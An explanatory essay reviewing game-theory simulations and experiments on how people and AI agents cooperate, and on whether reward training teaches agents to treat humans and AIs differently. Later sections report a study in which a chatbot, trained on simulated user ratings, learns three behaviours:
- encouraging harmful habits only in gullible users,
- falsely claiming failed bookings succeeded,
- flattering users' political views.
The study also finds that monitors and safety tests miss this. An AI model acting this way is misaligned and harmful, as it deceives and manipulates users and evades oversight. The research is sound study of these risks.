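Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations in two settings. In the first, a program generated a new game for every interaction, with varying numbers of players, options and payoffs. Populations of ten contained reciprocators, selfish players and altruists. At an error rate of 2.5%, reciprocators were the most common type when pairs met for at least three rounds, while selfish players were the most common when pairs met for fewer. In nine-round games, reciprocators outcompeted selfish players at error rates up to about 30%.

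Cooperation also evolved when players met only once but could watch how others behaved. It survived when more than 20% of actions were mistakes, but selfish players won when observers misperceived 7.5% or more of what they saw. Misperception does more harm because players form different beliefs while assuming they have all seen the same thing.

The second setting was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with populations of 100. The competitors included tit-for-tat, a more forgiving version of it, unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, an extortion strategy, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Defectors dominated populations without the reciprocator unless errors were rare or cooperation was very profitable. When the reciprocator was included, it was the most common strategy for nearly every combination of settings,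 and cooperation survived at error rates two to three times those at which the simpler strategies broke down.

These simulations favor inference in some ways. They count only payoffs from the games, with no penalty for the reciprocator's computations. The reciprocator also starts with a list of possible types that includes all its actual competitors. A new kind of exploiter might be harder to identify.

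The reciprocator sorts partners by how they treat others, and a human or an AI system could belong to either group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that, unlike displaying a tag, imitating cooperative behavior requires actually cooperating. If the reciprocator initially trusted partners with a certain visible tag, it would stop trusting a cheat with that tag after a few defections. An agent could likewise use "human" or "AI" as a first guess that the partner's conduct would soon override. But where humans and AI systems behave differently, the agent would still treat them differently on average.

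The reciprocator is also parochial, since it values only partners who it believes share its values. By values, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mean only how much a partner cares about others' welfare, not personal tastes. They suggest that including tastes could lead to in-group favoritism. An AI agent that defined shared values too broadly might cooperate with its own copies and treat most humans as outsiders.

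### When inference becomes cheap

In the example based on Frank's argument, lowering the cost of a check from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the threshold for checking from 25% cheats to 2.5%. Not checking is then the better choice over a much smaller range of cheat frequencies, but honest players are better off because everyone earns 3.9 instead of 3. About half of the honest players keep checking, since cheats would otherwise return. If a check cost more than 1, honest players would disappear.

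Easier deception has the opposite effect, as the example with halved costs shows. In Heller and Mohlin's model, a single cognitive level governs both deceiving and resisting deception, but in practice one may become easier faster than the other. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race between the two. Agents should put more effort into scrutiny as cheats cause greater losses, and more into manipulation as cheating brings greater gains. The race may end in a standoff or give one side a lasting advantage.

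In Heller and Mohlin's model, cognition lowers players' own payoffs, and the stability result depends on this. Trained networks may lack much of that protection, since inferring a partner's type need not lower their reward. The result does not carry over to such networks unless something in training plays the same role.

Behavior that ignores a partner's type can survive even when inferring that type takes no effort, provided nobody gains by deviating from it. When an efficient outcome is also an equilibrium, the gain from deviating, g, is zero, so Heller and Mohlin's condition holds however easy deception becomes. In a stag hunt, for example, a hunter who knows its partner's type and can make that partner believe anything still does best to hunt stag if the partner hunts stag.

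## Experiments on how people and AI systems differ as partners

People and AI systems can behave very differently as partners without giving a reward maximizer any reason to treat them differently. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is the clearest case. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. In one of them, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Defecting earns more against either partner, so the first premise of the argument holds in this game but the second fails.

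A number-guessing game provides less obvious evidence for the same point. Three players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play once against two other students and once against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The students' average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share who chose zero, the equilibrium choice, rose from 4% to 15%. Most of those who chose zero against the models said the models would reason their way to zero, and several expected them to cooperate by sharing the prize. Part of the drop may come from practice, because every student faced people first. The drop was no longer statistically significant when the one session that opened with the matching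 game against people was excluded.

The students were wrong about the models, which both chose 50. A player whose two human opponents average 29 hits the target by guessing about 17. That guess also beats these models, because any guess below 50 wins against two opponents who choose 50. But against two models that both chose zero, 17 would lose and only zero would earn a share of the prize. Teo's survey finds that models usually play closer to equilibrium than people in this game.

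In rock-paper-scissors, it matters how quickly a partner notices patterns. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models over 300 rounds against the same 15 programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people and found their opponents' patterns sooner, while a smaller open model did worse than people. The researchers then searched for short programs that predicted each group's moves. The best simple program for predicting people tracked how often the opponent had played each move, and those for the three stronger models also tracked which move tended to follow which.

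The people and the models never played each other, so any advice for an agent that meets both is an inference. An agent with a habit, such as playing rock after paper, could probably keep it longer against a person than against one of the stronger models. If so, its best response depends on the partner's type, and it should start randomizing earlier against one of those models.

### A repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2

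Repeated games are harder to judge because the best action depends on how the partner will react. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 students at two British universities play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players each got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. After each round, the match continued with probability 0.8, so matches lasted five rounds on average. Each student played seven matches, with a new partner or a freshly reset AI each time.

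Three groups of students knowingly played against GPT-5.2. One could not chat, one chatted before the first round of each match, and one chatted before every round. A fourth group played against other students and chatted before every round. Students cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one chat per match and 85% with a chat before every round. When they chatted before every round, students cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with other students, although this gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero in the last three matches. No group of students played each other without chat, so the experiment can't show whether people would have favored other people in that setting.

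GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in roughly 90% or more of matches in every group. When cooperation broke down, the student had defected first in 99.6% of cases without chat, 82% with a single chat and 95% with repeated chat. Without chat, GPT-5.2 almost always punished a defection, and more than half the time it kept punishing until the match ended, whereas students were more forgiving.

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated what share of players followed each of six strategies: tit-for-tat; unconditional cooperation; unconditional defection; grim trigger, which defects forever after any defection; a milder version of grim trigger, which defects for two rounds and then cooperates again; and win-stay, lose-shift. The last row of the table gives the estimated chance per round that a player does the opposite of what its strategy calls for.

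| Strategy | People facing AI, no chat | GPT-5.2, no chat | People facing AI, repeated chat | GPT-5.2, repeated chat | People facing people, repeated chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 0% | 40% | 23% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 90% | 0% | 64% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 8% | 12% | 0% | 28% |
| Two-round punishment | 0% | 2% | 21% | 0% | 5% |
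| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5% | 0% | 21% | 12% | 8% |
| Slips per round | 17% | 3% | 10% | 3% | 9% |

With repeated chat, people mostly reciprocated with other people, while the largest group of those facing the AI seemed to cooperate unconditionally.

### The best response to each kind of partner

We can use these shares to work out what a reward maximizer should do. Against a grim trigger partner who never slips, an agent that always cooperates earns 5 × 30 = 150 points per match on average, and one that always defects earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. The next table averages such payoffs over each column's mix of strategies and accounts for the partner's slips. It assumes that the agent never slips and that partners would play against it as they played in the experiment, so it assumes that GPT-5.2 would treat another AI as it treated students.

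| Partner | Always cooperate | Cooperate until the partner defects, then always defect | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 144 | 141 | 107 |
| People facing AI, no chat | 67 | 105 | 114 |
| GPT-5.2, repeated chat | 143 | 143 | 129 |
| People facing AI, repeated chat | 115 | 134 | 145 |
| People facing people, repeated chat | 118 | 128 | 122 |

Suppose there is no chat, and half of an agent's partners are people and half are GPT-5.2. If the agent ignores both its partner's identity and its partner's moves, it does best by defecting against everyone, which earns it 110 per match. If it cooperates until its partner defects, it earns 123. The best of these three policies is to cooperate with GPT-5.2 and defect against people, which earns 129 but requires knowing each partner's type. Under the second policy, the agent doesn't need to be told its partner's type, but it responds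 to the partner's past moves and so soon defects against most people.

The advice to defect against people depends on how often they slip. If people never slipped, cooperating until the partner defects would earn 117 points against them, compared with 103 for always defecting. The agent could then use that one policy with both types and lose only about 3 points per match with GPT-5.2. Always defecting earns more against people once their slip rate reaches about 8%, roughly half the estimated rate. That estimate also includes any behavior the six strategies don't describe, so some of the slips may be deliberate reactions. Without chat, people and GPT-5.2 clearly behave differently, but it is uncertain whether a label would help an agent that already watches its partner's moves.

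With repeated chat, the agent would by this calculation earn more reward by exploiting people who know they are dealing with an AI, because so many of them seem to cooperate whatever happens. The same is not true for people who are dealing with another person, so the agent's best response depends on what people believe about it.

This result is weaker than it looks in the table. Unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and grim trigger look the same until someone defects, and only 16% of the rounds in this group came after a defection. Anwar and Georgalos therefore warn against treating the shares as a clean split between unconditional and conditional cooperators. Without the slips, the advantage of always defecting also shrinks from 11 points to about 2. Students in this group let 68% of defections go unpunished, but GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so we can infer little from the data about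 how the students would treat an AI that promised to cooperate before every round and then defected every time.

### The machine penalty

The students who chatted with GPT-5.2 were unusually generous. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, reports that studies repeatedly find people cooperate less with partners identified as artificial, a pattern known as the machine penalty. This penalty lowers the cooperation an AI agent can expect from people who know what it is, but it is not evidence of how other AI systems will treat the agent.

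In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot. They lied to about half of the participants about which one they were playing with, to separate the effect of what participants believed about their partner from the effect of how the partner behaved.

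Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with people, whatever the label. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which canceled the bot's advantage. The label had no significant effect in the first round, but it did in the second and third, regardless of what the partner had done, and the gap lasted for the rest of the 50 rounds. Telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human made essentially no difference.

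The bot learned with an algorithm called S++, which keeps a target payoff and explores other strategies when its actual payoff falls below the target. The target starts at the payoff from mutual cooperation and gradually falls when the partner defects. As it falls, the algorithm becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Against people, the target fell well below its level in simulated games between two bots, and it fell further when people knew that they faced a bot. Payoffs alone were enough to move the algorithm toward different behavior with people and bots.

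The penalty also varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 in the United States. Some played a trust game. The first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. The AI players cooperated as often as people in the same country had cooperated with other people.

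In the United States, 75% of second players repaid a person's trust, but only 34% repaid an AI's. In Japan, the figures were 66% and 56%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most participants in both countries expected the AI to cooperate, so fear of being cheated does not explain the American result. Americans who exploited an AI also reported less guilt than Japanese participants did, averaging 0.7 compared with 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6.

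An AI that moves first gets 30 points if it stops and 70 if it trusts its partner and the partner repays, so it should trust if the chance of repayment is above 30/70, or about 43%. With an American who knows they are playing an AI, trust earns 0.34 × 70 = 24 points on average, so the AI should stop. With a Japanese partner, trust earns 39. With one of the experiment's American AI players, which repaid trust as often as Americans repaid each other, it earns about 52. An agent with both American and AI partners therefore gains by telling them apart. Because these AI players were programmed to match human behavior, the whole difference comes from Americans repaying an AI less often than they repay each other.

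Other Americans and Japanese played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma instead. Americans cooperated 49% of the time with people and 36% of the time with AI players, while the Japanese rates were 41% and 42%. The Americans' lower cooperation with AI players doesn't change the agent's best response, which is to defect whatever its partner does.

Even when people know they are playing with a machine, the size of the penalty depends on how the machine behaves. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,152 participants exchanged messages with a partner before each prisoner's dilemma. The AI partners were language models instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair, where "fair" meant balancing their own interest against the common one. People cooperated about as much with the fair agents as with other people,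 but less with the selfish ones. They also cooperated less with the cooperative agents, even though these almost always kept their promises and the fair agents sometimes broke theirs. According to the published version, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly but not when acting selfishly or altruistically*, participants knew they had a new partner in each of ten rounds, so they could not have been cooperating to protect a relationship.

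In an experiment with 1,198 people, Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that participants reciprocated much more with a machine when they knew that a person would receive its payoff. More than 160 earlier studies had handled the machine's payoff in very different ways, which may explain some of the differences in their results. An AI agent that openly acts for a human client might therefore face a smaller penalty than one that seems to act for nobody.

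### A group in which the label made no difference

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no machine penalty, although they had expected one. They put 236 people into groups of three and added a bot to each group as the fourth member. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which grew by half and was split equally. Some groups believed the bot was a person, and others believed it was an AI. The bot gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average.

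Contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two labels, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5. The researchers chose this margin after registering their plans, but the result is still more informative than a failure to find an effect. The label also had no detectable effect on how people played a later prisoner's dilemma or on what they considered acceptable.

However, participants saw only the group's total after each round, so they couldn't tell what the fourth member had given. The bot's strategy also had no significant effect on contributions, even though one version gave everything and another nothing. If people barely reacted to such a large difference in behavior, their indifference to the label is weak evidence about games in which they can see what each partner does. Each group also had a human majority. Mutzner and colleagues point to an earlier experiment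 that found a clear penalty when participants believed all their partners were machines. In that experiment, punishment removed the penalty only when combined with rewards.

In two-player games, people react to what a partner does. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, participants cooperated more with a program that played tit-for-tat or always cooperated than with one that chose at random, and less with one that always defected. This held when the researchers controlled for whether participants thought the partner was a bot or a person.

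A reward maximizer has little reason to identify its partners in the public goods game. Each token it contributes returns only 0.375 tokens to it directly, and participants did not raise their contributions enough in response to others' giving to cover the loss. Keeping every token is therefore the best policy whether the other members are people or AI systems, unless one type responds much more strongly than these participants did.

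### Choosing between people and bots

The difference between human and AI partners matters most directly when an agent can choose its partner. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, studied this choice in three experiments with 975 people. In each round, a selector could keep 10 points or invest them in one of two candidates. Investing tripled the points, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 to return. Before choosing, the selector could send both candidates a question and read their answers. In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were bots running on the language model GPT-4o.

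When the researchers did not reveal who was a bot, the bots returned 19.1 points on average and the human candidates 11.4. A selector choosing between one bot and one human would get back about 15.2 points on average by picking at random and 19.1 by always picking the bot, so knowing the types is worth about 3.9 points in such a round. Both types return more on average than the 10 points the selector could keep, so the label matters only for choosing a partner, not for deciding whether to invest.

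Answer length gave the selectors strong evidence of which candidates were bots. The bots' answers averaged 120 characters and the human answers 48. Always picking the candidate with the longer answer would have selected a bot in 95% of the rounds that offered one. The selectors chose a bot in only 63% of such rounds in the second half of the game, and over the whole first experiment they chose people and bots about equally often. They expected 12.8 points from people and 13.7 from bots, so they had hardly noticed that the bots were more generous. A model of their learning suggests that they attributed some of the bots' generosity to people and some of the people's selfishness to bots.

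In the second experiment, some groups saw a label identifying each candidate as a person or a bot. Selectors in these groups at first preferred people, choosing them 53% of the time and bots 36% of the time in the first two rounds. In the second half, they chose bots 54% of the time and people 39%. The label let them learn about each type separately, and what they learned overcame their initial preference. In a longer, 18-round experiment, selectors without labels also came to choose bots more often than people, but many stopped investing altogether.

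The third premise is that signals of type reach the agent in time, which these results show is different from being able to use them. The signal was present from the first message, and a one-line rule could have detected it, but people mostly missed it. Their failure is weak evidence that a trained agent would miss it too. Separate tests measure how well language models recognize whom they are talking to.

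### Where the first two premises hold

People and AI systems differed as partners in most of these games, but the difference changes an agent's best response in only some of them. It does so in the American trust game and in partner selection, where the agent has to rely on a partner before seeing what that partner will do. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, selfish play is best against every partner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the estimates suggest that an agent does better by treating the two types differently, but the evidence is inconclusive.

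In the trust game, a difference between two partner types affects the agent's best choice only if their repayment rates fall on opposite sides of a 43% threshold. Americans repaid an AI's trust 34% of the time and Japanese participants 56%, so this 22-point gap changes what the agent should do. The American AI players' rate was 75%, which is 19 points above the Japanese participants' rate, but both are above the threshold, so the agent should make the same choice with either type.

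The same comparison shows that "human" and "AI" may both be too broad to be the most useful categories. In the experiment by Wang, Song and colleagues, the language models ranged from almost always cooperating to mostly defecting, depending on their instructions. An agent that met all of them would gain more from learning which instructions its partner had than from learning that its partner was an AI.

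## Training experiments with mixed partners and mixed users

In the partner-selection experiment, people mostly missed a one-line rule that would have distinguished bots from humans. An agent in training plays many thousands of rounds and earns more reward whenever it happens on such a rule. The fourth premise of the argument is that training finds such rules. The experiments that test this premise use artificial partners and simulated users, so we can only infer from them whether training would teach an agent to tell people from AI systems.

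### Training with copies

In early work, researchers built type inference into agents by hand. Albrecht and colleagues, for example, gave their agents a list of possible types, so the agents would infer types even if doing so earned no reward. An agent that learns from scratch has no such list, and if it trains with only one kind of partner, telling partners apart earns it no extra reward.

Carroll and colleagues (2019) tested agents in the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn a joint reward for the dishes they serve. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves did poorly with partners that played more like humans.

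In the corridor example, suppose the delivery robot trains only with copies of itself, and all of them come to keep left, so it earns 1 at every meeting. The copying robot, which repeats its partner's side at the second meeting, would also earn 1, so the reward does not favor it. Now suppose half of the partners are people, who keep right 80% of the time. At the second meeting, the robot that always keeps left earns 1 with a robot partner and 0.2 with a person, or 0.60 on average. The copying robot earns 1 with a robot partner and 0.68 with a person, or 0.84 on average. With the same reward rule, the mixture of partners now favors the robot that responds to what its partner did.

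Designers can supply that mixture during training. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, with its 16 artificial partners, is a recent example.

### Learning to recognize a partner during a game

Weis and colleagues trained their agents on an unlabeled mixture of this kind in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Half of the games were against other learning agents and half were against fixed programs. In each of 100 rounds, both players earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, whatever the partner does.

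Each fixed program consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew all five at random between 0 and 1, so the programs ranged from ones that almost always cooperated to ones that almost always defected, with many unusual strategies in between.

A simplified version of these programs shows how much an agent could gain by knowing its partner's habits. Suppose a program reacts only to the agent's last move, cooperating with probability q_C after cooperation and q_D after defection. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 in the current round and raises its expected payoff in the next by 2(q_C − q_D), so it is worthwhile only if q_C exceeds q_D by more than one half. If both probabilities are random, that is true of one program in eight. An agent that always defects earns an average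 of 1 point per round against these programs, and an agent that knew each program's probabilities would earn about 0.04 more per round, or 4 points per game. The real programs also react to their own last move, which may give the agent more to exploit.

Weis and colleagues used two methods to train recurrent networks with an internal state of 128 numbers. The methods differ in what shapes that state. The first, called predictive policy improvement, trains the network to predict the next observation, action and reward from everything that has happened so far. The agent then uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds for each possible move, and shifts its choice toward the move with the higher predicted reward. The researchers first trained the network on 200,000 recorded games between pairs of fixed programs, then retrained it 30 times as new games came in.

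This method would learn to anticipate partners even if doing so earned no reward, because prediction is its training objective, so it provides little evidence about whether reward alone leads to inference. The second method, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a better test because it makes rewarded actions more likely and its network learns to predict only its own future reward. A2C agents trained only against fixed programs also learned to find the best response to a variety of programs during a game, as the predictive agents did.

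This supports the fourth premise for one simple game and one common algorithm. The partners had fixed habits, and a game of 100 rounds gives the agent plenty of time to act on what it learns in the early rounds.

### Why adapting makes an agent exploitable

A partner can exploit an agent that always looks for the best response. Suppose the partner never cooperates after the agent defects but cooperates 60% of the time after the agent cooperates. The agent earns 0 per round by defecting and 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 by cooperating, so it cooperates. Its partner earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. An agent that always defected could not be exploited this way, but it would also miss every chance of cooperation.

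Weis and colleagues trained extorting agents against a frozen one, and these agents found strategies of this sort. They earned about 0.9 per round with the predictive method and about 1.25 with A2C. Given the payoffs, the frozen A2C agent must have cooperated in at least 62.5% of the rounds and can't have averaged more than 0.5 itself. Weis and colleagues do not know whether the frozen A2C agent was easier to exploit or its opponent was better at exploiting it, although the irregular play suggests a complicated adversarial strategy.

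With A2C, cooperation grew between two extorters, but some of the five runs later fell back into mutual defection.

In the full mixture, where learning agents met both fixed programs and each other from the start, both methods ended in cooperation between the learning agents. In games recorded partway through training, the learning agents tried to extort each other in the opening rounds, then cooperated more as each responded to the other. They mostly defected once they had identified a partner as a fixed program that did not reciprocate as tit-for-tat does. The same reward rule, without labels, thus led them to treat learners differently from most fixed programs.

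Without the fixed programs, agents trained only with another learning agent and ended up defecting against each other instead of cooperating. Weis and colleagues attribute this to the agents having no reason to develop general methods for adapting to a partner.

### When the agents knew whom they faced

Weis and colleagues also gave the agents their partner's identity at the start of each game. An agent received its partner's entire strategy if the partner was a fixed program, or a row of zeros if it was another learning agent. The mixture of partners was the same, and the agents again ended in mutual defection. They earned 0 from each other, compared with 1 when they didn't have this information.

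An agent that can recognize a learner from the flag no longer has to watch how that learner plays, so it can follow one fixed plan with all learners. A partner gains nothing by cooperating with an agent that doesn't react to it, so training teaches the partner to defect, and the agent learns to defect for the same reason. Without the flag, each agent had to keep responding to the history of play because its partner might have been any of the fixed programs, and that responsiveness gave the other learner a reason to cooperate. This explanation goes a little beyond the experiment, which measured the agents' behavior and not what they had stopped attending to, but it agrees with Weis and colleagues' account.

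The result is compatible with Good's proof, which assumes the partner's behavior is fixed. In this experiment the partners were learning too, and they learned to treat an informed agent worse. The human customers who stayed away from an agent that could recognize them responded similarly, but they had to know what the agent could do. The learning agents knew nothing about each other's inputs, and training adjusted each of them to how the other played.

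So inferring a partner's type from its behavior and being told the type can have opposite effects. But the experiment is an imperfect guide for a designer considering adding a "human" or "AI" label to an agent's input. The agents in the experiment knew the exact habits of every fixed program, which is far more information than a label provides. An agent given only a label would still have much to learn about each person or AI system, and would probably keep responding to what they did. Humans also differ from both kinds of partner in the experiment. Unlike the fixed programs, they learn during a game, but most of them will not have adjusted to this particular agent over thousands of earlier games.

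### The price of a wrong guess

The agents in these experiments met the same mixture of partners throughout training. A deployed agent may meet a different mixture, and it can then lose reward by relying on the inferences it learned to make.

Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds with these payoffs against a partner that follows one of three strategies: unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. These strategies differ only after a defection, so the agent can't tell them apart while it cooperates. It can cooperate throughout, defect throughout on the guess that the partner is an unconditional cooperator, or test the partner by defecting in the first round, cooperating in the second and then responding to what it has seen.

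| Partner | Cooperate throughout | Defect throughout | Test the partner first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100 | 200 | 199 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100 | 2 | 99 |
| Grim trigger | 100 | 2 | 0 |

If partners are either unconditional cooperators or tit-for-tat players, testing loses 1 point with a tit-for-tat player and gains 99 with an unconditional cooperator, so it beats cooperating throughout when more than 1% of partners are unconditional cooperators. If the alternative is grim trigger, the partner never cooperates again after the test, so testing is better only when just over half of the partners cooperate unconditionally.

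If the agent trains in a population of 60% unconditional cooperators and 40% grim trigger players, its best policy is to defect from the first round, which earns 120.8 on average. If only 10% of the partners it meets after release cooperate unconditionally, the same policy earns 21.8, while an agent that never defected first would still earn 100. An agent that acts on a belief about its partners can limit its potential loss if the belief is wrong only by giving up some of its potential gain if the belief is right.

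An agent can learn this trade-off in training only if some of its partners punish it for testing them. Training with only forgiving simulated humans would teach it that testing people carries little penalty.

### Chatbots that learn which users to manipulate

Language models sometimes get their reward from the people they talk to. For example, a company might train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up ratings. This reward is identity-blind because the company applies the same rule to every user, but users differ in what they approve of.

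In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns from such ratings. A language model played the users and rated the replies. Using real people would have been expensive and, given what the chatbot learned to do, ethically doubtful.

In one of their settings, users describe a personal problem, such as gambling, heavy drinking or failed attempts to quit smoking, and the chatbot answers once. Before the user's message, the chatbot sees the user's age, occupation, short history, habits of thought and character traits. Another language model wrote tens of thousands of these descriptions across 12 kinds of problem. It gave some users traits implying that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the rest traits implying that they were independent. Williams and colleagues call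 the first group "gameable", and their simulation had these users approve of replies that encouraged the harmful habit.

The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already given it safety training. Each cycle of the new training collected a batch of conversations, then made replies like those in the highest-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the lowest-rated ones less likely. The cycles continued until ratings stopped rising.

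Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. To illustrate this, Williams and colleagues gave the trained model two descriptions that were nearly identical except for the user's character traits. The model encouraged the harmful habit in one case and gave appropriate advice in the other. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

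A chatbot that could not tell users apart would have earned less. Encouraging everyone would have displeased 98% of the users, and encouraging no one would have missed the ratings available from the other 2%. In the formula for the value of a signal, m is therefore 0.02. If a harmful reply gains as much with a gameable user as it loses with any other user, the chatbot should act on a cue only if that cue is more than 49 times as likely to come from a gameable user. User descriptions written for an experiment can easily be that informative. Real people seldom describe themselves as gullible, but Williams and colleagues report that the chatbot also learned to target gullible users when the descriptions did not reveal their gullibility.

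The 2% result also shows that training can pick up a change that raises the average rating very little. Noise in training could have hidden such a small gain, but the model learned the change anyway, possibly because of how this method picks its examples. In most runs, it trained on only about a sixteenth of the conversations, those with the highest and lowest ratings, so a rare group with extreme ratings may have a disproportionate effect. Williams and colleagues found similar results with a second method, which learned only from the best conversations, though it was slower and less reliable.

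### When the chatbot had no need to tell users apart

In another setting, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error. Users dislike hearing about errors, and none of them can see what the tool returned. The trained chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as though nothing had happened, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. It had no incentive to distinguish between users, because the same lie worked on all of them.

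If some users were AI systems that could read the tool's output, lying to them would earn the chatbot a bad rating. It would then get better ratings by lying only to people, much as the supply agent cheats only the partners who do not check. Williams and colleagues did not test this, but the chatbot would only need to do what it already did with gullible users.

In the other setting, where users asked about politics, the chatbot learned to infer each user's opinion from the wording of the question and to agree with it strongly, however extreme it was. The request itself was the signal of the user's type, so no designer could have removed that signal without removing the task.

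Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the particular paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. If annotators hold long conversations with the model themselves, they lose this protection, because the model can infer what each one is like from the conversation.

### Remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to stop the harmful behavior. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the chatbot encouraged gameable users nearly as much as before, though it looked safer on standard tests.

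Those tests, which measured flattery and toxic language, had been unreliable from the start. Chatbots that had learned to exploit every user often scored no worse on them than the original model, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the differences disappeared. The test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Similarly, a tester who draws partners only from the majority will conclude that an agent treats everyone alike.

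The second remedy used a stronger language model to read each conversation and veto the harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. Williams and colleagues tried four versions, which used a plain instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cutoff, and the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and their benefits did not add up when combined.

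In the booking setting, the filter caught the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip, which the filter tended to miss. In the setting with personal problems, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from the remaining borderline ones and then behaved in ways that the filter would have removed.

Neither remedy removed the incentive to tell users apart. Gameable users still rewarded behavior that other users did not, and the descriptions still showed which users were gameable.

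Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot write down its reasoning before it answered, which it had not done in training. In these notes, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for that particular user. When the researchers confronted it about treating users differently, the chatbot either ended the conversation or admitted that it tailored its replies. The notes may not reflect how the model reaches its answers, so they are weak evidence of intent. They do suggest that a chatbot can discriminate between users without writing down a plan to manipulate them, and that someone who checks its reasoning for such a plan may find only expressions of concern.

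The harmful behavior also increased in several Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. All the users were simulated, though, and the researchers decided in advance what each group would approve of. The experiment shows that a chatbot can find and use a difference between users if there is one, but it did not measure how many real users would reward harmful advice.

### Traits that spread without a reward of their own

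No reward in these experiments was for recognizing anyone. Recognition spread because it went together with high reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process for language models with an equation from evolutionary biology, named after the same George Price who helped to define evolutionary stability. In its simplest form, which applies when training follows the replicator equation, it reads

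d E[z] / dt = Cov(R, z).

Here z measures some trait of a response, R is the reward for that response, and E[z] is the average level of the trait. The trait becomes more common if responses that have it tend to get higher rewards, whether or not the trait causes those rewards.

Suppose the agent can act on a request at once or confirm the details first, and 20% of its responses take the partner's type into account. Those responses earn 8.5 on average, and the rest earn 7. The covariance between considering the partner's type and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.24, so responses that consider it become more common. Suppose also that half of these responses are condescending, compared with 10% of the others, and that tone has no effect on reward. Condescension starts out in 18% of all responses. Its covariance with reward is 0.4 × 0.24, or about 0.1, so it becomes more common too. If the two traits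 stay linked in the same way, half of all responses will be condescending by the time the agent always considers its partner's type.

Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. When they trained language models with a common reinforcement learning method, estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked how often the measured traits appeared. This suggests that an agent could pick up attitudes toward humans that no reward favored, merely because those attitudes accompanied a useful distinction between partner types.

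### Siding with the grader

In much of today's training, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and those scores determine the reward. The grader is not a partner in the sense used so far, because it does not take part in the task. But a model that works out which answers the grader scores highly can earn more reward, much as a model can by working out its partner's habits.

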